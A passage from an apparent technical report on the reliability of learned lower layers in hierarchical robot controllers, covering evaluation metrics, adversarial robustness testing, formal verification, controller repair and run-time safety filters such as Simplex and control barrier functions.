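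In all seven, reinforcement learning took place in a simulator before the controller started work. None of the developers clearly describes a policy that keeps updating while it controls the machine. The earlier OBELIX and stand-up robot learned on real hardware, but simulators are now fast enough to replace much of that practice. Hoeller and colleagues trained with 4,096 simulated robots at once. At the Yokkaichi plant, a learner that adjusted the valves as often as the operators did would get only 96 trials a day, and its mistakes could spoil the product.

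Switching learning off also keeps earlier tests relevant. The six months of operator review in Yokkaichi applied to the policy the operators had watched, and would have provided little evidence about one that kept changing.

The Yokkaichi controller has changed since its first trial, but Yokogawa's accounts of the change differ. According to the customer story, a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. According to the company's 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant. Chai reports that the model needed no changes or tuning in the second year, but also that it "learned new process dynamics". These statements may refer to different shutdowns, or "learned" may only mean that the existing policy coped with the new conditions.

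A policy that no longer learns can still respond to change if it has a memory. The delivery robot's locomotion layer uses recent sensor readings to estimate what kind of ground the robot is on, and its navigation layer avoids dead ends it has already tried. The rule that links memory to action stays the same, so memory only helps in situations similar to those in training. After searching a wide area, the robot sometimes filled its record of past positions and got stuck.

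For larger changes, engineers have to train and test a new version. According to the customer story, staff at Yokkaichi were already working on one meant to hold the liquid level within about 2 per cent of its target instead of 5. They planned to return to the existing version if the new one did not work.

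## Does a learned lower layer do what it is told?

If learning is switched off before deployment, earlier tests remain relevant, but only for what they measured. Most of the experiments described so far report a score for the whole task, but an engineer who wants to reuse a lower layer or put a new upper layer on top of it needs to know what happens after each command.

### Measuring predictability

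Three numbers describe how a lower layer responds to one command:

- The success rate is the share of attempts that end close enough to the subgoal.
- The tracking error is the average gap between what the command asked for and what the machine did, for example in metres or metres per second.
- The spread is how much the results vary when the same command starts from the same state. The usual measure is the variance.

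The table compares two invented controllers. Each receives the command "move 2 metres forward" five times, and a result within 0.25 m counts as a success.

| Controller | Distances covered (m) | Success rate | Average error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 0% | 1.00 m | 0.004 m² |
| B | 1.2, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.8 | 60% | 0.32 m | 0.256 m² |

Controller B is more accurate, but A is more predictable. If A always stops a metre short, an upper layer can command 3 metres to get 2, but it can't remove B's scatter by changing the command.

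All three numbers depend on the test conditions. A walking controller trained at speeds up to 1 m/s may follow a command of 0.8 m/s closely but fall over at 1.5 m/s, or it may follow both commands on concrete but fail to follow either on gravel. An engineer therefore has to repeat the measurements with commands and ground that the controller did not encounter in training, and record how much the numbers change.

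### What the overall score leaves out

The score for the whole task averages over the commands the upper layer happens to issue. Suppose 95 per cent of them are "go forward", which succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent are "turn left", which succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The overall success rate is then 96 per cent. At a site where half the commands are left turns, the same lower layer would succeed about 70 per cent of the time.

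A system can score well while ignoring its commands. OpenVLA-OFT is a policy that uses camera images and a written instruction to move a robot arm. The instruction plays the same role as a command from an upper layer, although the policy is not part of a reinforcement learning hierarchy. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports tests of the policy on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. In one set of tasks, LIBERO-Object, the experimenters replaced the instruction with one for a different task. The policy carried out the scene's usual task in 97 to 100 per cent of these episodes and the instructed task in 0 to 1 per cent. Its success rate was also 97 to 100 per cent when the instruction was gibberish. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that the same policy did about as well on these tasks with a blank instruction.

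Each scene in LIBERO-Object already shows which task to do, so the policy could learn the tasks without using the instructions. The usual test would not reveal this because it includes no unexpected instructions. Another policy, π0.5, relied more on the instructions, and replacing them with unreadable text cut its success rate on the same tasks to between 62 and 72 per cent.

### Reasons for missing a command

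The subgoal may be unreachable. If the upper layer allows 10 steps for a journey that takes 50, training the lower layer will not help. When Levy and colleagues left the subgoal tests out of Hierarchical Actor-Critic, the upper layers always learned to set subgoals that were too far away.

The command, or the situation in which it arrives, may also lie outside the training range. A neural network still produces an action, but the action itself does not show that it is a guess. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that policies with success rates above 90 per cent on the standard LIBERO tasks dropped to 0.0 per cent when the test changed the objects, starting states, instructions and surroundings. The policies kept making grasping movements even after an irrelevant item had replaced the target object. Because the test changed both scenes and commands, the drop does not show how much an unfamiliar command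 alone reduces performance.

A lower layer can also earn its local reward in a way the designer did not intend. In Dietterich's example of two adjoining rooms, the controller could earn its full reward by walking back out of the room that contained the goal. Similarly, in imitation learning, the OpenVLA-OFT policy could reproduce its LIBERO-Object training examples without using the instruction. A test that only adds up the local reward will miss such faults, so the engineer has to measure the intended result directly.

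Finally, further training of the lower layer may change behaviour that the upper layer relied on, as Hoeller and colleagues warned about their parkour robot. *Policy Compatible Skill Incremental Learning via Lazy Learning Interface* (2025) describes a test for this. The experimenters update a simulated kitchen robot's skills in several phases. After an update, they run the robot with an upper layer trained on the earlier skills, and then with a retrained one. If only the retrained upper layer does well, the new skills are sound but no longer match the old upper layer. The paper's method, SIL-C, checks each skill before using it and substitutes another when confidence is low.

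### How an upper layer hides a fault

An upper layer trained on the overall reward learns to compensate for the faults of its particular lower layer. Suppose a delivery robot's steering controller pulls 10 degrees to the left. The upper layer learns to aim 10 degrees to the right of every target, so the parcels still arrive. If an engineer later repairs the steering without retraining the upper layer, the robot will miss a target 10 m away by about 1.7 m.

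The upper layer can also hide the lower layer's faults by avoiding commands that often fail. If left turns often fail, the upper layer may learn to make three right turns instead, and the robot's logs will then contain few failed left turns. The parkour robot's navigation layer similarly sent the robot around tall boxes. Those detours helped the robot finish its courses, so its success rate on those courses does not measure how well it climbs tall boxes.

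Ghoshana Bista's 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning* warns that an upper layer may develop "strange compensating behavior" when the lower one is unreliable. Bista advises engineers to measure each skill's success separately before blaming the upper layer. This is practical advice, not an experimental result. According to the book, if the skills work but the task reward is poor, the upper layer is probably choosing the wrong skills. If the lower layer ignores its subgoals, its local reward may be too weak or the subgoals may be out of reach.

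Separate tests matter most when engineers want to reuse a skill. Klissarov and colleagues describe modularity as the property that lets a designer reuse the solution to a subtask without worrying about how it works. A steering controller that pulls to the left lacks this property, because it performs well only under an upper layer that has learned to compensate.

To test a skill on its own, an engineer freezes the lower layer, disconnects the upper one, and issues commands from a prepared list. The list should cover the whole permitted range, including commands the upper layer rarely uses, and the engineer should try each command from many starting states. If 1,000 randomly chosen attempts produce no failure, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 0.3 per cent. A rare combination of conditions may still cause a failure every time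 it occurs.

### Searching for falls

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for such combinations in the walking controllers of four-legged robots. They trained a second policy, the adversary, to make the robot fall. Depending on the experiment, the adversary could alter the velocity command, add an error to the robot's estimate of its orientation, or push the robot.

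The adversary learned by reinforcement learning, receiving −1 for every step that the robot stayed up and additional rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it and driving its joints past their torque limits. The additional rewards gave the adversary something to learn from before it had caused a fall. Another term in the training kept the adversary's output smooth, because real sensor errors do not jump between extremes at every step.

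An adversary trained on the reverse of the walking controller's own reward learned to make the robot walk badly, for example at the wrong speed, but not to make it fall. A search for low rewards can therefore miss the most dangerous failures.

The first target was a simple controller for walking at 0.4 m/s on flat ground. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The adversary, with the same limit of 100 N in each direction, made the robot fall every time. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and only three succeeded.

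The second target was a much more robust controller, which the winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robot competition. This time the adversary could change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s and turning rate by up to 0.5 radians per second, add up to 3 degrees of orientation error, and push on the feet with up to 15 N. It could not topple the robot with altered commands, orientation error or pushes alone, but it could with any two of them together.

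This is partly reassuring for a hierarchy, because an erratic upper layer could not topple this robot through such commands alone. However, the commands became dangerous when the robot's orientation estimate was also wrong. On flat indoor ground, the real robot's estimate was at times off by almost 3 degrees.

False commands combined with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees made both the simulated and the real robot lose their balance. Both kept their balance when Shi and colleagues scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, although a new search at that limit might still have found a way to topple them. For this competition controller, they report these thresholds but no failure rate. On simulated stairs, the adversary turned the robot towards the edge before attacking, so the order of commands can matter as much as their size.

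Conventional controllers can have these weaknesses too. The same method toppled a simulated robot run by a conventional controller that uses a model to plan the robot's movements.

Shi and colleagues then retrained the competition controller, with a 5 per cent chance that the robot would meet the adversary instead of random disturbances. New adversaries could no longer make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. On each of four types of terrain, the average tracking error changed by at most 0.008 m/s. An upper layer trained with the old controller would probably work with the new one, although the error may have changed more for particular commands.

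After the simple controller was retrained against pushes from one side, a new adversary toppled it by pushing from the other. Each search tends to settle on one type of attack, and the method is not guaranteed to find them all.

More recent studies have applied similar ideas to humanoids. *Keep on Going* (2025) uses adversarial training to make humanoid motion skills more robust. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the strongest push that a walking humanoid survives 80 per cent of the time, how long it takes to recover, and how far its velocity departs from the command. Compared with the best alternative, their controller withstood pushes 16.7 per cent stronger, recovered in 47.9 per cent less time and had a 35.4 per cent smaller velocity error.

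These measures are more informative than a count of falls, since a robot can stay upright and still fail to follow its command. But a robot pushed at the 80 per cent threshold falls one time in five. The recovery times and tracking errors are averages over push directions, so they could hide a weak side like the one in the simple four-legged controller.

### Limiting subgoals to nearby states

A designer can also restrict the upper layer to subgoals that a lower layer could reach in the time available. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an upper layer that issues a command every k steps. They define the distance between two states as the average number of steps that the best possible policy would need:

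d(s, s′) = min E[ steps from s to s′ under π ]

The minimum is over all policies π. A subgoal g is adjacent to the current state s if d(s, g) is at most k. The distance d differs from distance on a map, because a point 2 m away on the other side of a wall may take 40 steps to reach.

Under ideal conditions, the limit doesn't exclude any useful behaviour. Suppose the shortest route to a subgoal takes 25 steps and k is 10. The upper layer can instead command the point 10 steps along the route. Every part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, so the lower layer can take the same ten actions as before. Zhang and colleagues prove this for settings without randomness, in which the robot can get from any state to any other and the lower layer already acts optimally. A lower layer that is still learning does not yet act optimally, so it falls outside the proof.

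In practice, their method, HRAC, adds a penalty for distant subgoals to the upper layer's training:

penalty = η max( d(s, g)/k − 1, 0 )

where η sets the strength of the penalty. With k = 10, a subgoal 15 steps away costs 0.5η and one 8 steps away costs nothing. To judge distances, the system records which places the robot has travelled between within k steps, and trains a neural network on those records. It keeps records from all stages of training, so a short route that an earlier version of the lower layer found still counts.

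Zhang and colleagues compared HRAC with HIRO on two grid-world tasks and three ant tasks, with five runs each. HRAC learned faster and reached better results on every task except a grid maze with frequent rewards, where the two were about equal. HRAC also outperformed HIRO when the researchers added random noise to the ant's position, even though the proof does not cover randomness.

### Choosing subgoals with predictable outcomes

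A subgoal can be close enough and still be a poor choice. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) gives the example of a narrow doorway and a nearby hallway junction. The robot can reach both, but it gets through the doorway less reliably. The adjacency limit allows both because it depends on what the best policy could do. S3 builds on HRAC and adds a reward that steers the upper layer towards subgoals like the junction.

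A neural network learns from records of the starting state, the command, and the state c steps later, called the landing state. For each new state and command, it predicts a range of possible landing states as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. The uncertainty measure is the total variance:

Ψ = tr( Cov( landing state | state, command ) )

Cov is the covariance matrix of the predicted landing states, and tr sums its diagonal entries, which are the variances of the coordinates. The clusters are useful when a command can have two very different outcomes. Suppose a robot pushes a block that is equally likely to drop into a gap or jam, and the robot's final positions in the two cases are 2 m apart. The variance within each cluster might be only 0.01 m², but the total variance would then be 1.01 m².

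After each command, S3 changes the upper layer's reward by

β (Ψ_previous − Ψ_current)

where Ψ_current belongs to the command just completed and β sets the strength of the effect. With β = 1 and three commands whose uncertainties are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.2, the changes are −0.2, −0.8 and +0.8. The risky second command costs 0.8 at once, but the next command earns it back.

Without discounting, the extra rewards cancel except for the uncertainty of the last command. Srivastava and Jerath intend this, so that the extra reward speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. It also means that S3 creates little lasting preference for predictable subgoals. If the doorway earns more on average, a fully trained upper layer should still choose it.

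The table shows success rates in per cent, with standard errors, after 5 million steps and over five runs.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4 ± 5.4 | 5.9 ± 5.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Ant Push | 18.6 ± 10.7 | 13.4 ± 10.1 | 18.0 ± 18.0 |
| Ant Maze | 82.7 ± 2.4 | 79.0 ± 6.7 | 83.2 ± 3.9 |

Only the gain on Ant Fall is larger than the margins of error. Srivastava and Jerath explain that small differences in how the robot approaches the block in Ant Fall lead to very different outcomes, whereas walking through a maze is already predictable. The results on Ant Push vary too much to support a conclusion. Five runs would produce HRAC's 18.0 ± 18.0 if one succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the other four never did.

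The baselines date from 2018 and 2020. HIRO did much better on Ant Fall and Ant Push in its original paper, which allowed up to twice as many training steps and reported the best policy found. S3's advantage might therefore shrink with longer training.

The success rates are for the whole task, so they do not show how often the lower layer reached its subgoals. The evidence on predictability comes mainly from plots of landing states in Ant Push. After 1 million steps, the landing states were scattered, and many lay in an area where the robot risked pushing the block to where it would permanently cut off the goal. After 5 million steps, they formed a tight cluster outside that area.

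S3 can also make a faulty lower layer harder to notice. If the robot is unreliable at doorways, the upper layer may send it through fewer of them during training, so the lower layer gets less practice and the fault remains. But the network's predictions show which commands have uncertain outcomes, so an engineer could use them to decide which skills to test and retrain first.

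## What can be proved about a learned lower layer before it runs?

Tests and adversarial searches can reveal faults in a lower layer, but they cannot show that none remain. Formal verification tries to rule faults out by computing a bound on everything the controller could do from all the starting states, instead of running it from one after another. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with falsification, which looks for a case that breaks a requirement and guarantees nothing if it finds none. The adversary that toppled four-legged robots was a form of falsification.

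### From a starting set to a bound

A verifier needs a property (such as "the robot never touches the wall"), a set of starting states, and a model that predicts how the machine responds to each action. From these it computes a set that contains every state the machine could reach. If that set includes no unsafe state, the property holds from every starting state, including those nobody tested. If it includes an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because the computed set usually also contains states the machine can't reach.

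A lower layer also receives commands, so the starting set has to include every command the upper layer may issue. For example, a proof that covers commanded speeds up to 1 m/s does not apply when the upper layer commands 1.5 m/s.

Suppose a corridor ends in a wall at 10 m, and the upper layer commands the robot to stop at 8 m. The robot starts at a position x between 0 and 2 m. At each step, the lower layer moves it by half the remaining distance, u = (8 − x)/2. The table compares the positions the robot can reach with two computed bounds.

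| Step | Really reachable (m) | Simple bound (m) | Bound with a split starting range (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 4 to 5 | 3 to 6 | 3.5 to 5.5 |
| 2 | 6 to 6.5 | 4 to 8.5 | 5 to 7.5 |
| 3 | 7 to 7.25 | 3.75 to 10.5 | 5.4 to 8.9 |

To get the simple bound, the verifier computes the ranges of x and u separately and adds them. At the first step, the bound therefore includes a robot that starts at 2 m but makes the 4 m move of a robot that starts at 0. The excess grows, and by the third step the bound includes the wall, although the robot never passes 8 m. For the last column, the verifier splits the starting range into 0 to 1 m and 1 to 2 m and bounds each half separately. This proves the robot is safe for three steps.

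More steps require more splitting, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving the range of each of 12 variables gives 4,096 pieces.

A neural network has no formula as simple as the one for u, so many verifiers enclose each curved or kinked function inside the network between two straight lines, then combine these lines layer by layer into limits on the action. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) treats the machine's equations of motion in a similar way. The resulting bound can then reflect how position and action depend on each other over several steps, which reduces the kind of excess shown in the table.

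### One decision or the whole loop

A verifier can check a single decision without a model of the machine. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The verifier checks whether the policy avoids choosing "forward" for all sensor readings within a given margin of error.

Such a check can succeed even when the machine is about to crash. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. At 30 m from an obstacle, its controller may correctly choose full braking whatever the sensor error, but the car will still hit the obstacle. The mistake came earlier, when the controller let the car approach at that speed. To find it, the verifier has to check the closed loop, in which each action changes the state that the controller receives next. *The 6th International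 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the organisers' summary of a contest for verification tools, uses the term open-loop verification for checks of a network's output alone.

Checking single decisions is the more mature technology. Current solvers handle ordinary feedforward networks and, in some cases, networks for images. Exact solvers can return the input that causes a violation, which helps with debugging, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Marzari and colleagues tested policies for small tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, and found that solvers based on bounds scaled better as the number of checks grew.

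Some tools also map the inputs that lead to an unsafe action, so engineers know where to retrain. On one task, computing the exact map took 6,352 seconds. An approximate tool found 90.8 per cent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, and a sampling tool found 90.5 per cent in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent.

Closed-loop checks are much harder, and Marzari and colleagues consider scale the main obstacle. Most methods also assume that the machine's dynamics are known. Policies with a memory, such as the delivery robot's locomotion layer, are harder to verify because the verifier has to cover every memory content that a real history could produce. Its bound usually also includes contents that no real history could produce, and these cause false alarms. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder still because the usual approximations do not fit their internal functions.

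Akinwande and colleagues compared six closed-loop tools, including their own, CLIPPER, on 12 benchmark problems. The property being checked appears to hold in eight of them. CLIPPER proved it in six of those eight, and CORA, the strongest of the other tools, proved it in five. The table shows six of the eight problems.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
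| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | No proof |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |

None of the six tools solved the last two problems. The docking problem has only four state variables, so size alone does not determine the difficulty. But a four-legged robot with three joints in each leg has 24 joint angles and speeds, not counting the motion of its body, so the walking controllers in use today are well beyond the systems in this comparison.

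### Proof by parts

A hierarchy offers a way to divide the work, because its task already consists of subtasks. Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, assign one lower controller to each subtask and define four things for it:

- an entry set, which contains the states in which it may start
- an exit set, which contains the states in which its subtask counts as complete
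- a time limit
- a required success probability p.

A controller meets its requirement if, from every state in the entry set, it reaches the exit set within the time limit with probability at least p. If one controller's exit set overlaps another's entry set, the exit set must also lie entirely inside that entry set, so that the second controller can take over wherever the first finishes.

The upper layer then plans with a small model that leaves out the details of movement. In this model, running a controller leads to its exit set with probability p and to total failure otherwise. Neary and colleagues prove that if every controller meets its requirement, the real system succeeds at least as often as the model predicts. For controllers that run in a fixed order, this gives

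P(success) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Small failure rates add up quickly:

| Success rate of each subtask | 5 subtasks | 20 subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% |

For a guarantee of 95 per cent over 20 subtasks, each would have to succeed about 99.7 per cent of the time.

Multiplying the bounds requires each one to hold from every state in which the previous subtask can end, not just on average over those states. The controllers need not fail independently. Suppose a robot can enter a hall at any of 40 positions in a wide doorway. The controller for crossing the hall always succeeds from 39 of them but only 60 per cent of the time from the position at the far left. Its average is 99 per cent, but its bound can be no higher than 60 per cent. If the controller for reaching the doorway also succeeds 99 per cent of the time, multiplying by the average gives 98 per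 cent for both subtasks. But if that controller always finishes at the far left, the true figure is 0.99 × 0.6, or about 59 per cent.

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes an extreme case in a simulated nine-room building. The region where one subtask ended contained a trap the robot could not escape, so it could not complete the next subtask from there. The paper's method, AutoSpec, uses recorded attempts to find such places and shrinks the region to exclude them. The earlier controller then has a harder target, but the later one can succeed from its entry set.

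### The maze experiment

Neary and colleagues tested their method in a simulated maze with 12 possible subtasks, most of which meant crossing a room. The robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and each action had a 10 per cent chance of producing another action's result. Some rooms contained lava, which ended the attempt. The robot had to reach the goal with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

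The method repeats the following steps:

1. An optimiser finds the lowest success probabilities for the subtasks that would still allow 95 per cent overall.
2. The system picks the controller that is furthest below its requirement and trains it by reinforcement learning.
3. It runs that controller 300 times from random entry states to estimate its success rate.
4. If the controller has used up its training budget, the optimiser may no longer require more of it than this estimate.

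The system first chose the shortest route, which led through the lava rooms and needed four controllers. The controller for the upper lava room had to succeed about 97 per cent of the time. Because of the random slips, it reached only 88 per cent before its budget ran out, and no route that includes an 88 per cent step can succeed 95 per cent of the time. The optimiser switched to a longer route without lava, which needed five other controllers at 99 per cent each, as in the five-subtask example. Once these had learned, the system exceeded its target.

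Training took fewer than 2 million steps, compared with about 30 million for a single learner. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because the designer had given the hierarchy the start and end of each subtask. The step count also excludes the test runs. Controllers that the chosen routes did not need received no training. Results were similar in a second version of the maze, where the system rolled a ball through a physics simulator. In that version, the exit sets limited the ball's speed as well as its position, because the next controller might not have learned to handle a ball that arrived too fast.

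The theorem is proved, but it needs the lowest success rate from any entry state, and the maze experiment only estimated the average over random entry states. To account for sampling error in that average, Neary and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for the margin of error. With 300 runs and a measured rate of 99 per cent, it gives a lower bound of about 92 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and five such bounds multiply to 66 per cent. A sharper formula for counts of successes gives about 97 per cent each and 88 per cent together, which is still below the target. The system's predictions closely matched its measured success rate, so the estimates were good enough for choosing a route, but they did not guarantee 95 per cent success.

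Closed-loop verification could in principle replace the estimates with proved bounds. Ambadkar and colleagues point to a later method, CLAPS, that learns a policy with formal guarantees for each subtask.

### When one controller changes

A bound applies to one policy. After further training, engineers have to establish a new one, even if the average success rate has risen, because a controller that has become faster on most routes may have become worse from part of its entry set.

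Retraining one controller can also invalidate the bounds on the controllers that run after it. Suppose the old doorway controller always finished in the middle of the doorway, and engineers tested the hall controller only from there. After retraining, the doorway controller saves time by finishing at the far left. The hall controller's bound does not cover this starting point, even though the hall controller itself has not changed. If the hall controller now finishes in a different place too, the next controller's bound may also fail, and so may those further down the sequence.

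Fixed exit sets can stop this chain. If engineers proved the hall controller's bound for the whole doorway, that bound stays valid as long as the retrained controller's successful runs still end somewhere in the doorway, so only the retrained controller needs a new check. However, each controller then has to perform well even from places where the previous one may never finish.

Fixed sets also make controllers reusable. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) recombined trained controllers for a different task. In one case, before the system had taken a step in the new environment, their method correctly predicted that the combination would meet its target. Such a prediction relies on each controller facing the same conditions as before. If a room it crosses now has a wet floor, its old success rate no longer applies.

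### Repairing a controller that fails

If verification fails, further training may fix the fault but create another elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that instead changes the controller's actions only where the failed proof requires it. ReachECO works on controllers that divide the possible states into many small cells and choose one fixed action for each. The controllers tested in the paper learn by reinforcement learning but run as digital logic circuits.

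ReachECO computes the reachable states step by step. If they include an unsafe state, it searches for a different action at the previous step. If no action would help there, as with the car 30 m from the obstacle, it goes back another step and searches for a safe sequence from that point. Repairs for different failures can conflict because they may need different actions in the same cell, so a solver searches for one set of actions that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original policy. ReachECO then verifies the changed controller again. The repair is a small additional circuit that corrects the output only in the changed cells, so the controller does not need a separate fallback while it runs.

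Kresse and colleagues tested nine controllers on three simulated systems, and ReachECO certified all of them.

| System | Controllers | Time for verification and repair | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 | 19 s on average | About 13% of the policy on average |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 | 15, 23 and 65 minutes | 5 cells, no cells and 3,309 cells |
| Car avoiding two obstacles | 1 | 42 s | 39 cells |

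One docking controller passed without any change. Another needed 3,309 changes, which affected less than a thousandth of a per cent of its cells. Before them, it had been safe in only 75.9 per cent of test runs from the starting set. The changes did not reduce performance, and in the cruise control task the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

The car had completed 1,000 test runs without entering an unsafe state, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. Test runs rarely entered some of the cells that ReachECO changed. The tests may have missed a rare failure, or the bound may have included states that the car could never reach. In either case, the repair was necessary for the proof, but it may not have made the real car any safer.

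For the cruise control task, Kresse and colleagues also tried further training that rewarded safe behaviour, but none of the resulting controllers was safe in every test run. Another method retrained the controllers on failures found by a verifier. It produced certified controllers, but it changed almost all of their behaviour and required a list, in advance, of the states from which a crash was unavoidable. A small repair has a further advantage in a hierarchy, because the upper layer has learned to work with the old behaviour. Engineers still have to recheck the success probability of any subtask that passes through a changed cell.

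ReachECO's running time depends heavily on how far back it has to search. On a smaller version of the cruise control task, it took 163 seconds on average when it did not track states from which a crash was unavoidable. It took 29 seconds when it identified these states during the search, and 3 seconds when it had them from the start. ReachECO can also end without finding a repair, but this does not prove that no safe controller exists. All three systems have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues call larger systems the most important challenge. They tested single controllers, not hierarchies.

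### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to the model, and the real machine may behave differently. The method of Akinwande and colleagues allows for some of this difference. Its model can include any disturbance up to a stated size at every step, and the proof covers them all, but a strong gust or a worn brake may cause a larger one. Their benchmark proofs also cover the machine's position only at each step, so a robot that moves 2 m per step could still pass through a thin obstacle between steps. ReachECO covers the movement between steps, but this requires additional bounds, which must be derived correctly. Kresse and colleagues report that they first derived these bounds with help from generative AI and then reviewed them.

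Many closed-loop proofs assume that the controller receives the true state. If the position sensor in the corridor reads 3 m too low, the lower layer will head for 11 m instead of 8 and hit the wall, even though its control rule has not changed. A verifier can include a margin for sensor error, but someone has to choose its size. For the walking controller from the underground robot competition, a proof that allowed for only 2 degrees of orientation error would not have covered the real robot's indoor errors of almost 3 degrees.

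The stated property may also be wrong or incomplete. A robot that never moves satisfies "never touch the wall", so the engineer must also require progress. Even then, the definition of success can be faulty. A verifier using the definition from Dietterich's example of two adjoining rooms would have certified both controllers, although the robot never reached its goal.

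## What can a run-time safety filter guarantee?

While the machine runs, a safety filter checks each action the learned controller proposes and replaces any that could lead to harm. A proof made before deployment covers only the controller and conditions that the engineers analysed. A filter doesn't require anyone to analyse the neural network itself, so it can work with a controller that is too large to verify or is still learning. Engineers instead have to trust the filter, its model of the machine and the sensors.

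### Switching to a trusted controller

In the Simplex architecture, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University described in a 1996 report, a machine has two controllers. A learned controller normally runs the machine. The second is a simpler backup that engineers trust to keep the machine safe, although it usually does the task less well. A monitor switches to the backup when safety is at risk.

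The monitor has to switch to the backup before harm becomes unavoidable. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 2 m between checks if its monitor checks ten times a second. If the car needs 40 m to stop, the backup must take over at least 42 m from an obstacle.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used such a monitor for a simulated pendulum that must stay upright in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. At each step, the monitor predicts where the learned action would take the pendulum, then simulates the backup from there for up to 100 steps. It allows the action if the backup could keep the pendulum within its limits. After every permitted action, the backup can therefore still take over and recover if the next learned action fails the check.

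Engineers can also work out the set of recoverable states in advance. This makes the check faster, but the set is difficult to define without excluding many safe states.

### Changing the action as little as possible

A control barrier function lets the filter adjust an action instead of discarding it. The designer writes a function h of the machine's state that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

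dh/dt ≥ −κh

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and κ is a rate constant. Far from danger, h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. Among the permitted actions, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's choice.

Suppose a robot takes speed commands directly, and h is its spare distance to a wall. Driving towards the wall at speed v reduces h by v metres per second, so the condition becomes v ≤ κh. With 2 m to spare and κ = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 1 m/s, whatever speed the layer above commands. The table shows how the filter treats two commands as the robot gets closer.

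| Spare distance | Highest permitted speed | Command of 3 m/s becomes | Command of 0.4 m/s becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

A robot that always drives at the speed limit is 0.74 m from the wall after two seconds and 0.16 m after five, and never reaches it. This assumes that the filter acts continuously. If it updated the speed only every three seconds, the robot would start at 1 m/s and hit the wall after two seconds.

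### Robots that need distance to brake

Most machines cannot change speed instantly. A robot moving at 3 m/s with brakes that slow it at 1 m/s² needs 4.5 m to stop. If only 2 m remain, h is still positive, but a collision is already unavoidable.

The condition above fails here because the controller sets the acceleration a, and dh/dt depends only on the current speed. No choice of a can change it at that moment. The designer therefore needs a function that includes speed, such as

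h₂ = κ₁h − v

The filter applies the barrier condition to h₂, with a second rate constant κ₂. Written out for the robot and the wall, this gives

a ≤ κ₁κ₂h − (κ₁ + κ₂)v

With both constants at 0.5 per second, 2 m to spare and a speed of 1 m/s, a must be at most −0.5 m/s², so the robot has to start braking immediately. If it could brake at only 0.3 m/s², no possible action would satisfy the condition, so the designer has to choose constants that suit the brakes. Both h and h₂ must also be non-negative when the filter starts.

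### Filtering the lowest-level action

In a hierarchy, a filter could check the upper layer's commands or the lower layer's actions. Checking only the commands is not enough, because the lower layer can carry out a safe command unsafely. Suppose the robot is 0.2 m from the wall, where the speed limit is 0.1 m/s, and the upper layer commands 0.1 m/s. The filter allows this, but a tracking error like the delivery robot's average of 0.24 m/s could still drive this robot into the wall.

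A filter placed after the last learned layer checks what goes to the motors, so it catches mistakes from every layer above. The filter's model has to describe how the machine responds to motor commands, and engineers still have to trust any conventional controller below it. A low-level filter also has little information about the wider task. It can stop a robot at the end of a blocked corridor, but it cannot keep the upper layer from sending the robot there.

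### Barrier functions in simulated traffic

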